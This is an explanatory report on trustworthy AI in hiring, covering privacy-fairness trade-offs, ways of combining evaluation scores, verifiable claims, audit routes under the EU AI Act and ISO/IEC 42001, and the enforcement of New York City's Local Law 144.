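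Privacy can also conflict with fairness during training. Someone with access to a model can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. With the ranking tool, a nurse's current employer could learn that she had applied for a job elsewhere. Differential privacy limits this risk by requiring that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result of training by a factor of at most e^ε, usually with a tiny extra allowance. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and with ε = 0.1 it is about 1.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

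In the usual method, the training program works out how each record would change the model, cuts large changes down to a fixed limit, and adds random noise. Both steps disadvantage small groups. The training data includes few people like them, so their records would change the model more, and the program cuts those changes down. There are also too few of these records to outweigh the noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed this with handwritten digits. They kept only 500 of the 5,851 training images of the digit 8. An ordinary model still recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, while a model trained with differential privacy (ε of about 6) recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

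*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) also measured how well the noise protects each group. It compared models with and without differential privacy on six real datasets and one artificial one. The artificial dataset had 2,500 records in four subgroups, the smallest with about 50 people. Adding differential privacy reduced accuracy for that subgroup by 25 points and changed it by about 2 points or less for the others. The attackers' success fell to roughly the level of guessing for every subgroup except the smallest. Small groups are more exposed to begin with, because each person in a group of 50 accounts for a fiftieth of what the model learns about the group.

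The results on real data were more mixed. In records from a bank's marketing campaign, the noise reduced accuracy by 35 to 40 points for people with the favourable outcome, in both age groups, and slightly raised it for people without that outcome. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that fairness figures can improve in such cases only because every group does worse. If the ranking tool found 80% of qualified applicants in one group and 70% in another, and noise cut these to 40% and 38%, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 2, but the tool would miss most qualified applicants in both groups. The minority group also does not always lose the most accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found exceptions in two standard datasets, and suggests that the type of model, the privacy method and the complexity of each group's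 data also matter.

Part of this conflict comes from the choice of training method. *SoK* (2023), a survey, reports that PATE causes smaller disparities than the usual method at similar levels of privacy. PATE trains several models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) started with models trained on public images and used private training only to adapt them. The disparities between groups were then about the same as in equally accurate models trained without privacy protection, though a group may still need to be above some minimum size. The provider could collect more CVs from the small group to reach that size, but it would then hold more of the personal data it was trying to protect.

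### Minimum levels, weights or judgement

If the conflict is real, further measurement won't resolve it. NIST writes that analysis can show whether a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. It asks for the resolution to be transparent and "appropriately justifiable". An organisation can set a minimum level for every property, weight each property and add up the scores, or make a reasoned judgement and record it.

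Suppose an employer is choosing between two ranking tools, each scored from 0 to 1:

| | Validity | Robustness | Fairness | Transparency | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| System Y | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

X ranks first by average score, but Y ranks first if systems are compared by their lowest score. Changing the weights in the average can also put Y first. If fairness has a weight of w and the other three properties share the rest equally, X scores 0.833 − 0.333w and Y always scores 0.70, so Y wins once fairness has more than 40% of the weight. NIST's remark that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics supports Y. But choosing by the lowest score ignores the other scores, and would also rank Y above a system that scored 0.69 on fairness and 0.99 on the other three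 properties.

Both rules assume that 0.70 for fairness is worth the same as 0.70 for validity, and there is no natural exchange rate between the two. Suppose the fairness scores come from the gap in true positive rates, which is 10 points for X and 6 for Y. Somebody has to decide which gap scores zero:

| Gap that scores zero | Fairness of X and Y | Averages of X and Y | Lowest scores of X and Y |
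|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.00 and 0.40 | 0.625 and 0.625 | 0.00 and 0.40 |
| 20 points | 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.75 and 0.70 | 0.50 and 0.70 |
| 100 points | 0.90 and 0.94 | 0.85 and 0.76 | 0.75 and 0.70 |

The tools are the same in every row, but the averages tie on the 10-point scale and X wins under both rules on the 100-point scale.

Separate minimum levels avoid this problem because each property keeps its own units. "Finds at least 70% of the panel's choices" and "a gap of at most 10 points" can both be required without anyone deciding how many points of accuracy a point of fairness is worth. But both tools may pass, which leaves the choice open, or both may fail. For the second case, the EU expert group's guidelines say that if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system shouldn't go ahead in that form. The guidelines also say that some rights, such as human dignity, are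 absolute and that nobody may balance them against other interests. A weighted total can't express this, since a high enough score elsewhere can make up for almost any failure.

Judgement can account for things that scores omit, such as who is harmed by an error and whether they had any say. It is also the easiest of the three methods to use to justify a decision somebody has already made, which is why the guidelines call for written reasons. It is probably best to apply the minimum levels first, then use recorded judgement to choose among the systems that pass. Weights are then useful as a check. If a small change in them would reverse the choice, the record should include that fact.

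### How test suites for language models combine scores

DecodingTrust (2023) and TrustLLM (2024) were early attempts to test language models on many properties at once. DecodingTrust measures eight properties and ranks models on its public leaderboard by their average score. TrustLLM measures six, each with several narrower tests. When Steinle averaged all the scores within each benchmark, GPT-4 came first on TrustLLM and Llama-2 came first on DecodingTrust.

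DecodingTrust's scores show that the choice of rule can change which model ranks first, though the models are long out of date. With equal weights on its eight properties, Llama-2 ranks first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4 third. Giving the three robustness properties 60% of the total weight reverses that order. If models are ranked by their lowest score, GPT-3.5 comes first, because its lowest score (47 out of 100, for toxicity) is higher than any other model's.

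Steinle proposes drawing many sets of weights at random and reporting how often each model wins. A buyer who cares most about privacy can make the draw favor sets that give privacy more weight. In as many as 100 million draws, only 5 of TrustLLM's 21 models and 4 of DecodingTrust's 8 ever came first, so a buyer who is unsure of the weights can still rule out most candidates.

Newer proposals often test whether their rankings stay the same when the weights change. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025) combines three aspects of reliability with equal weights, and its top and bottom models kept their places under two other weightings. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far models adapt their register to a prompt, the same four models ranked at the top under every combined score, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. *StoreBench* (2026) tests AI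 agents that run an online shop and gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. Under two other weightings, the top four and last place stayed the same, and only two models in the middle changed places.

Rankings tend to survive a change of weights when the properties don't conflict, so this stability is less reassuring than it seems. Working back from the published totals of *StoreBench* shows that the models that did best in business were also the most reliable, in almost the same order, so nearly any weights would give the same ranking. GPT-4 and Llama-2, however, had opposite strengths, so the weights decided which ranked higher.

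A model can also score badly on one aspect even when the ranking is stable. *Beyond Hallucinations* treats a model with a total of 0.8 as suitable for use with minimal supervision. A model could reach that total with 1.0 on two aspects and 0.4 on robustness.

Raza and colleagues avoid a single total and report a profile of eight dimensions, each scored from 0 to 4. Anyone who needs a total for a particular decision must declare the weights before scoring and justify them for that use. Some failures also cap a score. If an agent asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact actions, for instance, it can get at most 1 for oversight. These rules make it harder to hide a weakness, but the exchange rate returns in the conversion to the 0–4 scale. A system that is right 80% of the time gets a 4 if the measure is a success rate, whereas an error rate of 20% gets a 1. (The framework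 assigns each measure to a scale in advance, so an evaluator can't pick the kinder one afterwards.)

In the health check that Bosch and colleagues drew from their interviews, a higher level isn't always better. They suggest, but haven't yet tested, that the controls an organisation needs depend on how much authority it gives the AI. This seems plausible for the ranking tool, because a version that rejects people automatically needs stricter oversight than one that only sorts CVs. The minimum level for oversight should therefore depend on which version the employer uses.

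### A decision for the ranking tool

Suppose nurses trained abroad make up 2% of the past CVs the provider could train on. It builds three versions of the tool and tests each on 250 strong applicants from each group. It also has a specialist try to work out whose CVs were in the training data. The figures are invented:

| Version | Strong applicants found, trained locally | Strong applicants found, trained abroad | Specialist's success | Result |
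|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on past CVs without noise | 80% | 78% | Well above guessing | Fails on privacy |
| Trained on past CVs with noise | 79% | 60% | About the level of guessing | Fails on fairness |
| Public language model, not trained on past CVs | 75% | 73% | No past CVs to find | Meets every minimum |

If the provider had looked only at the first two versions, it would have had to choose between privacy and fairness. The third version meets both requirements and finds enough strong applicants to pass the accuracy test, but it leaves about 5 in every 100 strong applicants off a shortlist they would have reached with the first version. The record of the decision should give that figure and say who is worse off, in this case applicants who will never know they were affected. It should also list the designs the provider tried, name the people who agreed to the choice, and state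 what would lead the provider to reconsider it, such as a method of private training that works for a group this small.

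## Showing others that the requirements are met

The provider has chosen a version of the tool and recorded its reasons, but others have little reason to believe the figures in the record. An employer that reads "finds 75% of strong applicants" won't spend 1,000 hours checking, and a rejected applicant has no access to the tool. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) started from the same problem. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders could rarely tell whether a developer kept to them. The report makes a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, technologies and institutions that keep aircraft safe, rather than on the manufacturer's publicity. AI had few equivalents.

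The report recommends making "verifiable claims", which are statements that could turn out to be false and that evidence can support or undermine. For instance, the provider could claim that the true positive rates for women and men differed by at most 10 percentage points on its 25 test vacancies.

### Ten ways to check a claim

The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and recommends ten mechanisms, in three groups:

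| Group | Mechanism | Claim it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | What the developer says about safety, security, privacy or fairness is accurate |
| Institutions | Red team exercises, in which people attack the system to find its faults | The system withstands misuse and attack |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults | The system has few serious faults that outsiders can find |
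| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | The developer admits failures and guards against known risks |
| Software | Audit trails | The system was built, and reached its outputs, in the way the developer describes |
| Software | Interpretability | The system reaches its outputs for acceptable reasons |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Nobody can see or extract the personal data used in training |
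| Hardware | Secure hardware | Data and models stay safe even if an intruder controls the rest of the computer |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | A project used the resources that the developer reports |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | A result holds up when people with no financial interest repeat it |

Some of these suit large laboratories better than a small provider. If a laboratory had far more computing power than its reported projects needed, an auditor could ask what the rest was for, but a tool that ranks CVs doesn't need that check. Remote attestation, a related technique, would be more useful for such a tool. A computer uses a secret key to sign a statement of which software it is running, so an employer could confirm that the version scoring its CVs is the one the auditor tested.

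Brundage and colleagues also suggest using Claims-Arguments-Evidence, a format from safety engineering. For the ranking tool, the claim might be that it finds at least 70% of strong applicants, and the evidence would be the panel test. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, here that experienced recruiters who read every CV can recognise a strong applicant. Writing the argument down lets critics challenge it directly, for example by pointing out that a CV shows little about bedside manner.

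The report describes three limits of verifiable claims. Narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, but people usually care more about the broad ones. For example, an auditor can confirm the gap on 25 vacancies, but an applicant wants to know whether the tool is fair to her. A verifiable claim may also go unchecked because no customer asks for a check. And when somebody shows that a claim is false, the people it harms may lack the power to force a change.

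### Comparison with the OECD principles

To compare the mechanisms with the OECD principles, one can ask which of them would help to check each principle:

| OECD principle | Mechanisms that help most | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Computing power for academics spreads resources more widely; measuring computing power is a start on estimating energy use | Very little |
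| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Bias bounties; privacy-preserving machine learning | Good on fairness and privacy, little on the rest |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Interpretability; audit trails | Partial; no mechanism for telling people that AI is in use |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Red team exercises; safety bounties; secure hardware | Considerable |
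| 1.5 Accountability | Third-party auditing; audit trails; sharing of incidents | Closest of the five |

Brundage and colleagues ask for nearly the same traceability as the OECD. Their log would contain the records the OECD asks for and would run from the first definition of the problem to the investigation of an accident. Investigators could use it much as they use an aircraft's flight recorder.

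The gap on inclusive growth exists partly because the report concentrates on safety, security, fairness and privacy. But the report also warns that broad claims about benefits to society are hard to verify. If the provider claimed that its tool opens nursing to people who would otherwise be overlooked, logs and red-teaming could not confirm it. Someone would have to compare who was hired before and after employers adopted the tool, and rule out other causes for any difference.

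### What became of the proposals

Progress since 2020 has been uneven. Audit trails have advanced most, because the EU AI Act now requires high-risk systems to keep logs. Twitter ran a bias bounty in 2021 on the software that cropped users' photographs. Nvidia has built secure hardware, previously available only on general-purpose chips, into chips designed for AI. In 2024 the US government began a pilot scheme that gives academics computing power. Some companies, including AI21 Labs, now disclose less about their computing power.

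*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party audits of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The auditors would have secure access to confidential information and would examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions about safety and which models it uses only internally. According to the paper, no such audits existed as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Companies could influence the timing, scope and publication of work that drew on private information. Most assessments were one-off tests of systems that the companies kept changing.

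The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The first level is roughly the best of current practice. The paper gives an early example, in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and says the top two aren't yet feasible.

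Several co-authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain if auditing spread. This is a reason to be cautious about the recommendations, but less so about the description of current practice, which the companies could easily contradict if it were wrong.

The proposal doesn't cover firms that only build on someone else's model, as the provider of the ranking tool does, but Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. This seems too strong for accuracy, because a panel can test the tool's shortlists without knowing anything about the model. It is more convincing for privacy, since the provider can't see what the model's developer does with the CVs it receives.

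They also recommend that a finding lapse automatically once its assumptions stop being true, which is easy to apply to the ranking tool. An audit report could state the tool version, occupations and shortlist length it covers, and expire when the provider changes the scoring.

### Four routes for the provider

| Route | Who checks | What a good result shows | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment with the EU's ALTAI checklist | The provider | The provider has considered the EU experts' seven requirements | The provider, in staff time |
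| Conformity assessment under the AI Act | For recruitment tools, the provider | The provider declares that the tool meets the Act and takes legal responsibility for saying so | The provider |
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certifier | The organisation has a working system for managing its AI | The organisation that wants the certificate |
| Independent audit | An outside auditor | Particular claims held for the version and data tested | Usually the company under audit |

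**ALTAI.** The Commission's expert group published its Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in July 2020, after trying out an earlier version on several hundred organisations and individuals. It asks questions under each of the seven requirements, such as whether the organisation has a strategy for avoiding unfair bias. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if its tool had a selection ratio of 0.4. The list has no pass mark, and nobody checks the answers. It is an easy way to notice omissions early in a project, but a completed copy is weak evidence for anyone outside the company.

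**Conformity assessment.** Whether the provider may do this alone depends on the kind of system, under Article 43 of the Act:

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit scoring and the other listed uses, apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission; otherwise an outside body |
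| AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, often an outside body |

The provider of the ranking tool can therefore assess itself, even if the standards on accuracy and robustness never appear. The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment but appears not to have done so.

The provider has to check its quality management against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. It also has to confirm that it designed the tool, and will monitor it, as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product, registers the tool in an EU database and keeps the documents for ten years. If the provider has followed a cited standard, an annex will help it organise the evidence. The European Commission explains that each annex will match the Act's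 requirements to the standard's clauses.

Like ALTAI, this is self-assessment, but lying is riskier because an authority can demand the documents, and a company that gives it misleading information faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. An employer or applicant can't demand the documents and sees little more than the declaration. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as one warning from other industries, since regulators left too much of its certification to the manufacturer.

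The evidence may also concern a slightly different product from the one a customer receives. Ferrario imagines a vendor that sells face-recognition systems to two airports. Both systems use the same models and are equally accurate, but one is faster. The authorities consider them the same system, and the vendor doesn't. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test of its own for deciding whether two systems are the same, so it can be unclear whether evidence about one counts for the other. The provider of the ranking tool would face the same question if a hospital asked for a version that gives local experience more weight. A panel test of the standard version wouldn't show how well the hospital's version chooses nurses.

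**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, covering its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and improvements. Dhiman counts 38 controls in its main annex. An accredited certifier examines the organisation and returns every year to check that its management system still works. The certificate typically lasts three years.

Unlike the first two routes, certification involves an outsider, but the outsider examines the provider's management processes, not its product. A certified provider should have a procedure for testing its tool for bias and somebody responsible for acting on the result, but the tool could still miss half of the qualified women. The certificate also isn't evidence of compliance with the AI Act. US lawmakers have occasionally given the standard some legal weight. Colorado's original AI law recognised it, along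 with the NIST framework, as a basis for a defence in court, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

An **independent audit** is the only route in which an outsider tests the tool itself. The auditor needn't repeat all the provider's work. For example, the auditor could pick 5 of the 25 nursing vacancies at random and have a new panel of three read the CVs, which would take about 200 hours instead of 1,000. The panel would make 100 choices, so the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. If the provider claimed 75% and the true figure was 55%, the audit would very probably expose the error, but it couldn't distinguish 75% from 70%. The auditor has to choose the vacancies after the provider has committed to its results, or the provider could take special care over those five.

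The difficulty is deciding who pays for the audit. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues left open whether it should be the companies under audit, the larger firms in the industry or taxpayers. The 2026 paper warns about the usual arrangement, in which the company pays its own auditor, and cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. It calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard terms that stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay. The provider's customers could share the cost and choose the auditor. If fifty employers did so, each would pay for about four hours of reading.

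The EU will require a conformity assessment for the ranking tool from December 2027. The most useful addition is an independent audit of the tool's accuracy and fairness. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is worth the expense mainly if customers insist on it.

### When an audit became law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year. Under Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, they must also publish the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. Among other conditions for independence, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit or have a direct financial interest in either, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

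The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4, well below the federal guideline of four-fifths (0.8), and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Publishing the results was meant to let applicants avoid employers with poor results and to push employers and vendors towards fairer tools.

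Even when an audit is compulsory, the auditor and the employer have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules mostly let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer may leave out data from certain periods if it discloses the omission. The auditor counts people whose sex or race is unknown but excludes them from the ratios.

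For tools that produce scores, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the top 20 are 8 women and 12 men, the ratio for the shortlist is 0.67. The ranking tool both scores and shortlists, so an auditor could probably justify either figure.

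### What researchers could and couldn't find

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acted as job seekers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) and searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The study can't show how many of the employers that posted nothing broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one be covered, and each decides for itself whether the law covers it. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, but it may also have no such tool, have decided that its tool is exempt, or have sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues use the term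 "null compliance" for such cases, where the public can't tell whether the employer has complied.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. The share of covered employers that posted an audit depends on how many of the 391 the law covered, which nobody knows:

| Assumed share of the 391 that the law covers | Employers covered | Share of those that posted an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 90% |
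| 26% | 102 | 18% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |

The middle row uses the share of US organisations that used AI for personnel work in 2024, from surveys cited by Wang and colleagues. That figure includes many tools the law wouldn't cover, so it is only a rough guide.

The audits themselves are just as hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad ratios also had good reason not to publish them, because the ratios could be used as evidence in a discrimination suit. Such a suit can cost much more than the fine for not publishing, which is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by the calculation in *Null Compliance*. If only employers with good results publish, the published ratios will look good however biased the other tools are.

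At first, enforcement depended on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. This isn't surprising, since an applicant who never receives a notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarises other findings, including that the department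 handled complaints inconsistently and made little effort to look for violations nobody had complained about.

The 17 potential violations are unproven, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a violation rate for the whole city. The comparison is still damning because both teams examined the same companies.

The department agreed to most of the 13 recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has since gained more money, more staff, a new division for research and analytics, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among the department's early priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More staff should help the department catch more employers that ignore the law, but employers can still decide for themselves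 that their tools are exempt.

### A failed law or an invisible effect?

Enforcement of Local Law 144 failed in the first two years, because the department overlooked problems that other officials could find. Compliance was probably poor, though nobody has measured it. Nobody knows whether the law reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues say it could have increased discrimination without researchers being able to tell.

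Lawmakers copying the law should look for something other than audits if audits made no difference to hiring, but if nobody could see what difference they made, lawmakers should first fix what the public can see. New York has no central register of audits, so the students had to search one website at a time. The city could require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses a hiring tool, including any it considers exempt, and to file its audits in one place. The public could then learn something from the absence of an audit.

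The EU has avoided part of this problem. The AI Act places most duties on the provider, which has the access to the software that employers and their auditors in New York often lack. A tool that scores individual applicants stays high-risk however little weight the employer gives the score. The provider also has to register the tool in a database, so a tool that is on sale but not listed there would be a fairly clear sign of a violation. But registration doesn't show how the tool treats applicants, and the Act doesn't require the provider to publish impact ratios.

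Even a complete set of New York audits would show only how often each group is selected. To find out whether tools had become fairer to qualified applicants, researchers would need true positive rates by group, which neither law requires anyone to publish.
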